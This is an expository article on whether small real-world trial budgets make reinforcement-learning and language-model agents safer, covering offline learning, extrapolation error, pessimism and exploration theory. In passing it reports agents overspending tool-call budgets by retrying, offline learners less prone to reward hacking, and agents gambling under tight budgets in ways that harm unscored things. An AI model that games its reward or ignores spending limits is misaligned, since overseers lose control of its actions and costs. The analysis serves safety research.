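# Whether limiting real-world trials makes AI systems safer or riskier

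## Interaction budgets and the two opposing claims

An interaction budget is the number of real-world trials, steps or checks that an AI system may use before or while it acts. Budgets are often small because trials cost money, take time or put people and equipment at risk. A hospital cannot try arbitrary treatments to see what happens, and a factory has one heating plant, which responds slowly. Researchers disagree about how a small budget affects safety. A system that runs few trials has few chances to do damage while it learns, but it also learns little and then has to act on models, old records and assumptions that nobody has checked against the real system.

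In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google gave a learning controller three hours of live trials, meaning actions on the real system rather than a simulator or copy. The controller varied fan speeds and water valves at random, but the engineers kept every setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how far it could move in one 30-second step. They then fitted a model of how temperature and air pressure respond, and let a controller built on that model run the server floor's cooling for about a day. For comparison, they built a second controller from 56 times as much data, a week of logs from the existing equipment running without any experimenting.

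The controller with the three hours of trials held temperature and pressure closer to their targets, and when conditions were on target, its fans and water cost about 7% less. The old equipment had kept the floor so steady that its logs contained little information about what happens when a valve moves. A third controller also had three hours of live data, but it had applied its current best guess at each step, without deliberate variation. It cost 27% more to run than the controller that had experimented. The chilled water reaching the cooling units was somewhat warmer during this third run, but the ranking was the same at every combination of water temperature and server load. All three controllers stayed near their targets most of the time, so the case is about precision and cost and provides little evidence about accidents.

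### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to the heating network of a research factory. The state includes the storage-tank temperatures, the demand for heat, the price of electricity and which units are running. Every three minutes the controller picks one of three settings for each of four units (two gas-fired engines, a boiler and a storage tank), which makes 81 possible actions. The reward combines the running costs with penalties for water that is too cold and for switching the engines on too often.

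A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Many methods improve a policy by estimating a value function. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward the system can expect from s onwards, with later rewards usually counting a little less. Q(s, a) is the same total if the system takes action a first. If Q is accurate, the system can simply take the action with the highest Q(s, a). Other methods use a learned model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The data-centre controller used such a model. Every 30 seconds it searched for the sequence of fan and valve settings with the lowest predicted cost, carried out only the first step, and searched again.

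A system's prior is whatever it assumes before it sees data from the task, such as known physics, a simulator, a starting policy, a language model's pretraining or a store of memories. The factory controller's prior was a simulator, and it learned from nothing else. Engineers had tuned the simulator to within 5% or 6% of the measured energy use over two days. Over 90 simulated days, the controller's operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the plant's existing rules. Over three days on the real plant, its operating cost was higher than theirs, at 8.6 cents compared with 8.3, and its shortfall in supply temperature was 3.5 kelvin, compared with 1.1. The two live runs were short and started from different conditions, so the exact gap means little. Lademann and colleagues had also arranged for the old rules to take over whenever the buffer tank left its permitted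 temperature range, which limited the effect of a wrong prior.

### What a budget can count

The tightest budget is zero live trials. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, a system learns its policy from a fixed record of past actions and outcomes. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose those actions, such as plant operators or doctors. The data support is the set of situations and actions that the record covers. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as supported in a state if the record contains it there with more than some small frequency, so a state that never occurs in the record has no supported actions. The zero budget applies only to learning, and the policy still acts on the real system once it is deployed.

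Some budgets count deployments, meaning the number of times the data-collecting policy changes during learning, regardless of how much data each version gathers. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) proposed this measure. A hospital that approved five treatment policies in turn, each for a thousand patients, would have made five deployments and treated five thousand patients. The distinction matters when every new policy needs its own safety review. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, changes its policy half a million to a million times while learning a simulated robotics task.

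Other budgets are measured in episodes, samples or hours on the real system. The commercial cooling plant in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) produced one sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day. The plant's manager expected the learning controller to match the existing one within a few weeks, which left it several thousand samples to learn from.

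For agents built on language models, the cap usually applies within a single task. The agent may learn nothing lasting from its steps, but it uses them to gather information about the task. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains such models to operate robot arms, allows 80 robot actions and between 80 and 200 calls to the model per episode. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses "interaction budget" to mean the maximum number of turns. In its experiments, agents given extra reinforcement learning did better than the models they were trained from when they had many turns. With few turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent also may not adapt to its cap. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was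 30 or 100.

A budget can also limit the number of checks an agent makes before acting. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives agents a set of inherited memories, each linked to the record behind it, and lets them open two records before they decide. Any memory they leave unchecked may be out of date.

These caps differ in how strictly they limit trials. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) put a price on each tool call and a hard limit on total spending. Strong models often exceeded the limit by retrying, even when they saw their remaining budget after every call. A stated budget limits trials only if something outside the model enforces it.

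Two other quantities are easy to confuse with an interaction budget. The first is a cost limit, which is the amount of harm or rule-breaking a system is allowed. Some papers call that a "budget" too, but a system can stay under a cost limit through a million trials or exceed it in one. The second is the number of times the finished system acts. A cooling controller that learned in three hours and then made a decision every 30 seconds would make about a million decisions a year.

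### The case for fewer trials and the case against

Batch methods took shape in the mid-2000s, mainly as a way to learn from fewer interactions. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to derive a policy from a set of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, stored every past step and reused it at each update of a neural network, so that "reasonably few interactions with the plant" were needed. The safety argument came to prominence with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways in which learning systems could cause accidents. Its consecutive sections on safe exploration, which means learning by live trials while keeping the resulting harm below a limit, and on how systems behave in conditions unlike their training contain arguments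 for both sides of the present dispute.

The case for fewer trials starts from the fact that a learning system has to take actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Common methods of exploring do not account for danger. Some occasionally pick an action at random, while others treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can crash into the ground, and some actions are irreversible. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot, which may experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

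Training without live trials removes that danger from the learning stage. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes offline training as essentially free of risk. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a study of public policy for such systems, adds that an offline learner is less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, because it cannot search for loopholes. Auditing is also easier, since there is only one dataset and one policy to document. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the strongest claim, calling offline learning "an intrinsically safe learning algorithm". It supports this with a theorem that the learned policy will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The theorem requires that the dataset cover only safe states and that at least one safe policy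 never leave the dataset. The paper considers this easy to arrange because designers can filter unsafe states out of the data, though they can do this only if they recognise which states are unsafe.

The case against fewer trials is about what happens after learning. Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that online learning, where the system gathers its own data as it goes, can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning "can be unsafe because it cannot verify extrapolations". An online learner that overrates an action will eventually try it and see the disappointing result, but an offline learner can't correct itself this way. Its mistake is called an extrapolation error, which means it wrongly predicts the value of an action or situation that its data doesn't cover. The usual remedy is pessimism, which scores each action by a low estimate of its value so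 that the system avoids actions it knows little about.

A model's low error on historical logs gives little protection. At the cooling plant with 300 samples a day, the existing controller followed fixed rules, and many of its actions never changed in most of a year of logs. A model fitted to those logs scored well because the data varied so little, but the score didn't show how the model would perform on actions the controller had never taken. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns more generally that learned systems may perform badly outside their training conditions and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". For example, an agent running a power grid might wrongly classify a region as short of power with high confidence, and overload the lines. An automatic safety check that also depends on a learned model may fail silently in the same conditions. The paper favours doing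 as much exploration as possible in simulation, but says some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

### Adding up the harm

The two arguments are compatible, since one concerns harm during learning and the other harm in use. A single sum can hold both. Let n be the number of live trials in learning, e the expected harm per trial, M the number of later uses, and d(n) the expected harm per use after n trials. Then:

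total expected harm = n × e + M × d(n)

In offline learning, n = 0, so the first term is zero and the total is M × d(0). Calling offline training "free of risk" can mean only that the first term is zero. The theorem about safe records in effect gives a condition under which d(0) is close to zero. Bista warns that d(0) may be large and that nobody can measure it from the record alone.

The number of trials that minimizes total harm depends on M, the number of uses. Suppose, for illustration, that each trial causes an expected harm of e = 0.01 and that the harm per use after n trials is d(n) = 0.05/√n. One more trial adds 0.01 to the total harm and reduces the harm from later use by about M × 0.025/n^1.5. Total harm is lowest when these amounts are equal, which happens when n^1.5 = 2.5 × M. That gives about 9 trials for 10 uses and about 855 for 10,000 uses.

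| Later uses (M) | Trials (n) | Harm in learning | Harm in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 855 | 8.55 | 0.02 | 8.57 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.09 | 166.67 | 166.76 |
| 10,000 | 855 | 8.55 | 17.10 | 25.65 |

A budget of 9 trials is therefore right for a system that will act ten times, but for one that will act ten thousand times it leads to more than six times the harm of the better budget. If the cap applies within a single task and nothing carries over to the next, M is 1 and the example favours about 2 trials. Checks such as opening a record usually harm nobody, so e is near zero and the only reasons to stop checking are time and money.

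But if d is flat, the fewest trials are best, because each trial adds its own harm and improves nothing. A flat d can mean that the prior is already good or that the trials teach nothing, however bad the prior is.

Riedmiller's pole-balancing experiments provide a measured example of a declining curve, although from a simulation. Each training episode consisted of random pushes until the pole fell, so every trial did exactly one unit of harm. He repeated the experiment 50 times for each number of episodes and counted the runs whose controller then passed every test. The success rate was 46% after 50 episodes, 88% after 100, 96% after 150 and 100% after 200. The share of failed runs can stand in for d(n), though it overstates d because a controller that failed a single test counts as a failure. On those figures, going from 50 episodes to 100 causes 50 more falls in training and prevents 0.42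 of a fall per later use, so the extra falls are offset after about 120 uses. Going from 150 to 200 prevents only 0.04 of a fall per use, so offsetting the extra falls takes 1,250 uses.

For a real system, e can often be estimated and M is roughly known in advance. The evidence has to show the shape of d(n), which cannot be determined by counting trials. For example, two of the data-centre controllers each had three hours on the same server floor, but the one that never deliberately varied its settings performed worse than a third controller trained only on old logs.

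## Theory: why little data produces overconfident choices, and what caution costs

A system that learns from a small record has to estimate how good each action is and then choose one. Choosing can turn harmless errors in these estimates into a biased result. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the record contains 100 tries of each of nine actions and one try of the tenth. Each try returns the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error (the typical size of an estimate's mistake) is then 0.1 for the average of 100 tries and 1 for the single try.

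A greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimated value. On this record, it picks the barely tried action about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. When it does, the action's estimated value averages about 0.9, although its true value is 0. Picking the highest of ten individually unbiased estimates creates this bias, because the highest is usually one that chance has pushed upwards, and chance moves an estimate most where there is least data.

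In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse one-step choices of this sort, known as bandit problems, and call the effect "spurious correlation". The policy and the errors come from the same data, so the policy tends to favour actions whose value the data happen to exaggerate. They distinguish this from "intrinsic uncertainty", the loss caused by data that contain too little information about the best policy. A better decision rule can remove spurious correlation, but reducing intrinsic uncertainty requires different data.

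More data on the nine familiar actions does not help. With 10,000 tries of each, their estimates would all be very close to 0, and the greedy rule would pick the tenth action about 49% of the time. Adding 99 tries of the tenth action to the original record instead would reduce that to 10%.

### How the error spreads

The system in the example had at least one try of every action. Records of larger tasks contain no tries at all of most actions in most states, and a neural network fills the gaps. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace the resulting extrapolation error to three causes:

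- The record may contain nothing similar to the action in question, in which case the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- If an action has random consequences, a few recorded outcomes can misrepresent the true odds.
- The fitting procedure gives most weight to situations that occur often in the record, so the network may be inaccurate in the situations that a new policy will reach.

Common networks also tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025). If a plant's logs showed cooling improve as a valve opened from 30% to 60%, such a network would tend to predict further improvement up to 100%. Measurements on four datasets of simulated robot tasks are consistent with this. The recorded actions had an average size of 62% to 84% of the permitted maximum, but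 the actions with the highest learned value averaged 95% to 99% of it.

In a task with many steps, an error in one state also affects the estimates for earlier states. Most value-based methods learn with the Bellman update, which revises the value of each recorded action as follows:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The action a′ is the one the new policy would take in s′, not one taken from the record, and the policy usually prefers it because its estimated value is the highest. If nobody ever took a′ in s′, the update copies an untested estimate into the value of an action that the record covers well. The next round of updates then passes any error back to the preceding states.

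These errors add up over the steps of a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps without discounting, each with a fresh copy of the ten-action choice. Every policy earns 0 on average. At each step, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.48, so a learner that works back from the last step predicts a total of about 9.6. If the record held 100 tries of every action, the prediction would be about 3.

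Live trials would expose these overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues add that overestimation may help a learner that can run such trials, because it leads the learner to explore.

### Exploiting the errors of a learned model

In systems that plan with a learned model, the equivalent failure is model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) explains that a model fitted to a fixed record is unreliable in situations the record doesn't cover, and that a policy that plans in the model "will find and exploit exactly those unreliable transitions". A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If an error in the model makes outcomes look better than they are, the plans that rely on that error will look best. For example, a route planner whose map lacks one wall will send people through the wall whenever that looks shorter.

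This can happen even when the model has a good average score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model can have low prediction error and still rank policies in the wrong order. The map may be right about 999 walls out of 1,000, but its average accuracy doesn't help if the route that looks best runs through the wall it leaves out.

A small record makes the problem worse because, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, limited data cannot single out one model of the dynamics. A planner that relies on a single fitted model therefore assumes that model is the true one, even though many others fit the data equally well.

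A policy that plans in a learned model doesn't always exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when such a policy swung up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper tentatively attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, so that fresh observations could compensate for the model's mistakes. Google's data-centre controller also replanned at every step.

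But a short plan has to end with an estimate of everything that follows, and that estimate may be too high. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that without the usual penalties for leaving the data, they needed simulated runs of several hundred steps to keep overestimation under control. Long runs rely less on the final estimate but give errors in the model more time to build up, so their method also had to limit those errors.

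### Pessimism and its guarantee

In the simplest form of pessimism, the system picks the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) − c/√n(s, a)

where Q̂(s, a) is the estimate, n(s, a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and c sets the degree of caution. Four times as much data halves the penalty. In the ten-action example, subtracting two standard errors means c = 2. The familiar actions lose 0.2 each and the barely tried one loses 2, which cuts its share of the choices from 44% to about 3%.

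Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the record and from the values already computed for the following step. It then subtracts a penalty Γ, clips the result to the range of possible rewards and picks the action with the highest value. Because the algorithm subtracts the penalty at every step, the Bellman update passes back low estimates instead of inflated ones. For the 20-step task above, subtracting two standard errors (without the clipping) changes the predicted total from 9.6 to about −0.8, slightly below the true value of 0.

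They prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's shortfall satisfies

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2 × (expected sum of the penalties Γ along the best policy's path)

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy from the starting state s and V(s) is the value of the learned one. Only the states and actions that the best policy would visit appear on the right-hand side. Gaps elsewhere in the record don't affect the limit, whereas a greedy rule can fail because of any poorly covered action.

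Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short argument for the one-step case. If every action's true value lies within its penalty of the estimate, the chosen action is worth at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's, because the rule chooses the action with the highest penalised estimate. The best action's penalised estimate is at most two penalties below its true value, so the shortfall is at most twice the best action's penalty.

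The guarantee requires valid penalties and a record from the same system the policy will control. To be useful, it also requires coverage, meaning the record must contain the situations and actions of the best policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* states this condition formally. It takes the ratio of how often the best policy would visit each state and action to how often that pair occurs in the data, and the largest such ratio must be finite. If the best policy ever takes an action that the data never contain, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. The data do not have to cover every other policy. Where coverage is good, Jin and colleagues show that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs.

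A large but finite ratio is also a problem. Steier's (2026) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats coverage as one of the factors that multiply the amount of data a learner needs. Poor coverage can make a guarantee uninformative no matter how simple the task is, and when the ratio is infinite, no method can reliably improve on existing practice without further assumptions. Steier advises estimating coverage before using a policy and holding the policy back if coverage is poor.

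In the ten-action example, if the best action is one of the nine familiar ones, the cautious rule's choice is within 0.4 of it, provided every true value lies within two standard errors of its estimate. If the barely tried action is best, the choice is only guaranteed to be within 4 of it, which is no help if the actions' values differ by only 1.

The theorem also concerns only reward. It limits how far a policy's reward can fall short of the best policy's, but the policy can still cause harm that the reward leaves out or repeat harm that the recorded actions caused. That is why the "survival instinct" theorem requires the recorded data to contain only safe states.

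### Measuring ignorance with several models

Counting tries only works when the same states recur. A robot's joint angles or a plant's temperatures almost never repeat exactly, so n(s, a) would be zero nearly everywhere. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should learn to give similar answers where data are plentiful, but their answers can differ where data are scarce. The size of these differences is a rough measure of the uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

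*MOPO* (2020), a widely used method for learning from records, uses an ensemble of models to predict each next state. It replaces the estimated reward r̂(s, a) with r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u is the largest standard deviation that any model predicts and λ sets the degree of caution. This u measures the noise that the models predict in the outcome, which is not quite the same as how much they disagree. In the paper's comparisons, penalties based on either quantity did much better than no penalty. The two did about equally well on standard tasks, but the predicted standard deviation did better on tasks that took the policy outside the recorded behaviour.

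These measures are least reliable far from the data, where they matter most. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that accurate uncertainty estimates are hard to get from neural networks even on familiar data. Here the estimates must also be accurate after the new policy has moved away from the data. Networks of the same design may extend the same trend in a straight line and so produce the same wrong answer. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports that methods relying only on an ensemble of value estimates can need as many as 500 networks. The guarantee for pessimism assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, but with an ensemble, nobody can check this where there are no data.

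### What a fixed record cannot teach

Two theoretical results from 2020 show that a fixed record can be inadequate even under generous assumptions. Both concern function approximation, where the learner estimates values with a formula based on a situation's features instead of keeping a separate count for every state.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and that the recorded data covers those features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, a modest amount of data is enough for a one-step prediction. But they prove that for tasks with H steps, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples just to estimate how good a given policy is. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples.

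In the construction with these numbers, each step has ten states that appear in the record and one that does not. The missing state's features make its value √10, or about 3.2, times that of a recorded state, so any error in the estimate grows by the same factor. The missing state's estimate then feeds into the recorded states one step earlier, where the error grows again, so that over ten steps it grows 100,000-fold.

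The policy is worth 1 in one version of the task and 0 in the other. In the recorded data, the two versions differ only in the last step's reward of plus or minus 1, which averages 0.00001 in the first version and 0 in the second. Detecting so small a difference takes billions of samples. But a single live trial would show which version it is, because the task starts in the state missing from the record, where the first reward is about 0.68 in one version and 0 in the other.

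In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020), the learner sees the exact reward and the exact odds of each outcome for every recorded action, which is equivalent to trying each one infinitely many times. A helper who knows the family of possible problems, but not which one is real, picks the best actions to record. The optimal values are again a weighted sum of known features. Even so, the number of different actions the record must contain can grow exponentially with the number of features.

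In one of Zanette's constructions, the learner can take a safe action worth 0.5 or choose from a continuous range of other actions. One tiny region of that range may give a reward. If it does, the best action is worth 1, and if not, every action in the range is worth 0. The region's position varies from problem to problem. If 20 numbers describe each action and γ is 0.99, a fixed record needs more than 70 billion different actions to guarantee that it includes one from the region. The outcomes of the recorded actions reveal where the region is, but by then nobody can add to the record. A learner that can choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones needs only 21.

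Repeating the recorded actions cannot help in Zanette's problem, because the learner already has their exact outcomes. In the problem of Wang and colleagues, repetition helps, but too slowly to be practical. Both constructions are worst cases, and real tasks may be much easier. Wang and colleagues show that far less data is enough if the new policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, or if the features meet a stronger condition that prevents errors from growing at each step. In Zanette's problem, the learner can also take the safe action, which does no harm but may miss a gain of 0.5.

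### The price of caution

The true value of the barely tried action affects how often each rule picks it. In the table below, the other nine actions are still worth 0. The cautious rule subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, and the optimistic rule adds two.

| True value of the barely tried action | Optimistic rule | Greedy rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 74% | 13% | 0.2% |
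| 0 | 95% | 44% | 3% |
| 1 | over 99% | 80% | 17% |

If the action is worth 1, the greedy rule finds it about 80% of the time and the cautious rule about 17%. The cautious rule therefore gives up most of the possible gain to avoid a 13% chance of a loss. If values of 1 and −1 are equally likely, the greedy rule averages 0.34 and the cautious rule 0.08. The cautious rule does better only if harmful surprises are more than about five times as likely as good ones, or if a loss counts for more than about five times as much as an equal gain. Those conditions may well hold for an established medical treatment or a well-tuned plant, where most untried actions are probably worse than current practice. The table's figures also depend on one try giving a fair hint of an action's value, which it doesn't for rare accidents.

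The optimistic rule is a standard way to explore when a system can run live trials. A bad pick in that setting uses up one trial, but it can become permanent if the system has learned from a fixed record. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

Xiao and colleagues compare the three rules mathematically for one-step choices. In the worst case all three do about equally well, because the least-tried action limits them all. No rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. The cautious rule does well when the record contains many tries of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well when the record covers all the bad actions thoroughly, as in the bottom row of the table, because the unfamiliar actions must then be better.

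Conditions that favour optimism are rarer than those that favour caution. Xiao and colleagues consider records that contain many tries of a random subset of the actions and one try of each of the others. With ten actions, five of them well covered, the cautious rule has a tighter limit on its loss than the optimistic rule in at least 251 of the 252 possible subsets. With only two actions, this falls to half of the subsets. Real records don't cover actions at random, but those produced by competent operators or doctors are likely to contain good actions.

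The size of the penalty also matters. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls a standard penalty, H/√n(s, a), "overly pessimistic". This penalty allows for outcomes that vary over the whole range of possible rewards, from 0 to H, while a refined version uses the actual variation in the data. With H = 100 and 100 recorded tries, the standard penalty is about 10, ignoring constants. If outcomes vary by about 1, the main part of the refined penalty is about 0.1, so the system can use many more of the actions in its record.

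Methods that use networks to estimate their uncertainty have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that one of them, MOPO, should in theory only improve on the recorded behaviour, but often fails to match expert performance even when the record contains it. Lin and colleagues argue that too much pessimism keeps a policy robust but makes it less able to generalise. They instead keep a range of plausible models and allow limited moves outside the data. Ni and colleagues also plan with many plausible models, and maximise the average result across them. In a bandit example with a low-quality record, this worked well where a conservative rule failed.

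Whether a system with little data does harm or misses a benefit therefore depends on how it treats actions it knows little about. In the introduction's sum, d(0) was the expected harm per use of a system that had no live trials. If the barely tried action is worth −1, the same 901 recorded tries give a d(0) of about 0.74 under the optimistic rule, 0.13 under the greedy rule and 0.002 under the cautious rule.

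## Theory: how the number of trials affects exploration, gambling and proof of safety

A system that can still run live trials can try an unfamiliar action and see what happens instead of judging it from old records. Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how many remain, and for some goals, having fewer left makes risky actions more attractive. The number of trials also limits what anyone can learn about the system's safety.

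### Exploration with few trials left

Suppose a known option pays 0.5 points per trial. A new option pays 1 point every time with probability 0.1, and otherwise it never pays anything. One try reveals which. With N trials left, an agent that stays with the known option earns 0.5N. An agent that tries the new one earns N if it is good. If not, the agent wastes one trial and goes back to the known option. Its expected total is

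0.1 × N + 0.9 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.55N − 0.45

which is more than 0.5N only if N is greater than 9. With five trials left, trying the new option loses 0.2 points on average, and with 100 left it gains about 4.6.

Dimitrakakis, in *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, derives a general version of this rule. Let q be the known option's pay, p the chance that the new option pays at least δ more, and N the number of trials that follow the experiment. Exploring is worthwhile if

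N × δ × p > q − (q + δ) × p

The left-hand side is what the agent expects to gain after the experiment, and the right-hand side is what it expects to give up during it. In the example, 0.05N must exceed 0.4, so more than eight trials must follow the experiment, making more than nine in total, as before.

The same effect appears in clinical trials, where each patient's result can guide the treatment of later patients. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out that the same results have a different value near the start of a trial than near its end. An optimal rule for assigning treatments must therefore track how many patients remain as well as each treatment's successes and failures.

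The threshold of nine depends on favourable assumptions. If the agent needed five tries to tell whether the new option was good, the threshold would be 45. Even if one try was enough, a bad option that did L points of damage before the agent dropped it would raise the threshold to 9 + 18L, or 189 trials for 10 points of damage. Dimitrakakis assumes a limit on how bad an action's expected reward can be, because otherwise exploratory actions would be "too risky to be taken at all". If a bad option destroyed the agent, trying it would earn 0.1N on average, compared with 0.5N for the known option, so no number of remaining trials could justify trying it.

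A simulator can replace some of the missing trials. Suppose one correctly predicts whether the new option is good 90% of the time. A favourable prediction raises the chance that the option is good from 10% to 50%, and the agent should try it if at least two trials remain. An unfavourable prediction lowers the chance to 1 in 82, and the agent should try the option only if more than 81 trials remain.

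A short horizon thus gives a reward-maximising agent a reason to stick with the option it knows, which supports small trial budgets as long as that option is acceptable. But if designers allow five trials during learning and then use the policy 10,000 times, trying the new option once early on is worth about 500 points to them on average. An agent that counts only its reward during the five trials will never try it.

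### Gambling to reach a target

Now suppose an agent must collect 10 points within three trials and that falling short is worth nothing. A safe action earns 1 point per trial, so it cannot reach the target. A gamble earns 10 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The agent's best strategy is to gamble until it wins or runs out of trials, which gives it a 27% chance of success. The gamble averages 1 point, the same as the safe action, but the agent should still gamble if the average is lower. With a 5% chance of winning, the gamble averages half a point, yet three attempts still give the agent a 14% chance of reaching the target.

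With ten trials, the safe action is certain to succeed. The table shows how the best strategy changes with the budget.

| Trials allowed | Best strategy | Chance of success | Average number of failed gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safe action | 100% | 0 |
| 9 | Gamble until it wins | 61% | 5.5 |
| 3 | Gamble until it wins | 27% | 2.4 |
| 1 | Gamble once | 10% | 0.9 |

Suppose each failed gamble in this example harms something that the score leaves out. Cutting the budget from ten trials to nine, just below what the safe method needs, then raises the harm from zero to its highest level. Further cuts reduce the harm because the agent has fewer chances to gamble.

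The classic treatment of such problems is *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. Shepp (2009) describes its premise as a gambler in a casino who must repay a debt or be killed by the mafia. Siegrist's exposition of the same name explains the simplest version. The gambler can stake any amount they have, doubles the stake with probability p and loses it otherwise, and plays until they are ruined or reach a target. "Timid play" means betting one dollar each time, while "bold play" means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

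Suppose the gambler has $50, needs $100 and wins each bet with probability 0.45. Bold play is a single bet, so it succeeds 45% of the time. Timid play succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, because the casino is almost certain to come out ahead over many small bets. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. If the probability of winning each bet is 0.55 instead, timid play succeeds more than 99.99% of the time and bold play only 55%. *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) shows that timid play is optimal whenever every bet has at least an even chance of winning.

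That result for favourable odds depends on having enough bets. A gambler who has $50 and one bet left must stake all of it to have any chance of reaching $100, so when p is 0.55 the chance of success is 55%. With three bets left, the best strategy succeeds 57% of the time. A limit on the number of trials can therefore force a gambler to take large risks when small bets would almost certainly have succeeded without the limit.

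Yao (2007), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems*, proves that bold play is optimal in unfavourable games with limited playing time if the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. Without those conditions, however, other stakes can be better. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that under some limits on the size of each bet, betting as boldly as the rules allow is not always best either.

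The argument for gambling holds only if reaching the target is all that matters. Siegrist notes that every bet in an unfair game lowers the gambler's expected fortune, so someone who just wants more money should not play. In the ten-point example, an agent that could stop and report failure without penalty would do so if the penalty for a failed gamble were more than one-ninth of the value of success. An agent that could ask for seven more trials could finish the task safely. Designers can thus remove much of the incentive to gamble by giving credit for partial results or honest failure, even if they cannot provide more trials. Experiments are needed to show whether actual agents respond to pressure in this way.

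### Exploring agents and irreversible harm

In the first example, a failed experiment used up only one trial. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that a system can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

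An agent is "asymptotically optimal" in the strong sense if its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position, in every environment whose odds a computer could calculate. The agent may make any number of mistakes along the way. Even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues use that word because a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities. For example, a person with a pen could seriously harm themselves.

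The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after 1,000 attempts, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment is identical except that attempt 1,001 would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it would stop there as well, miss the reward, and fail to be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every course of action for as long as it has the chance. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

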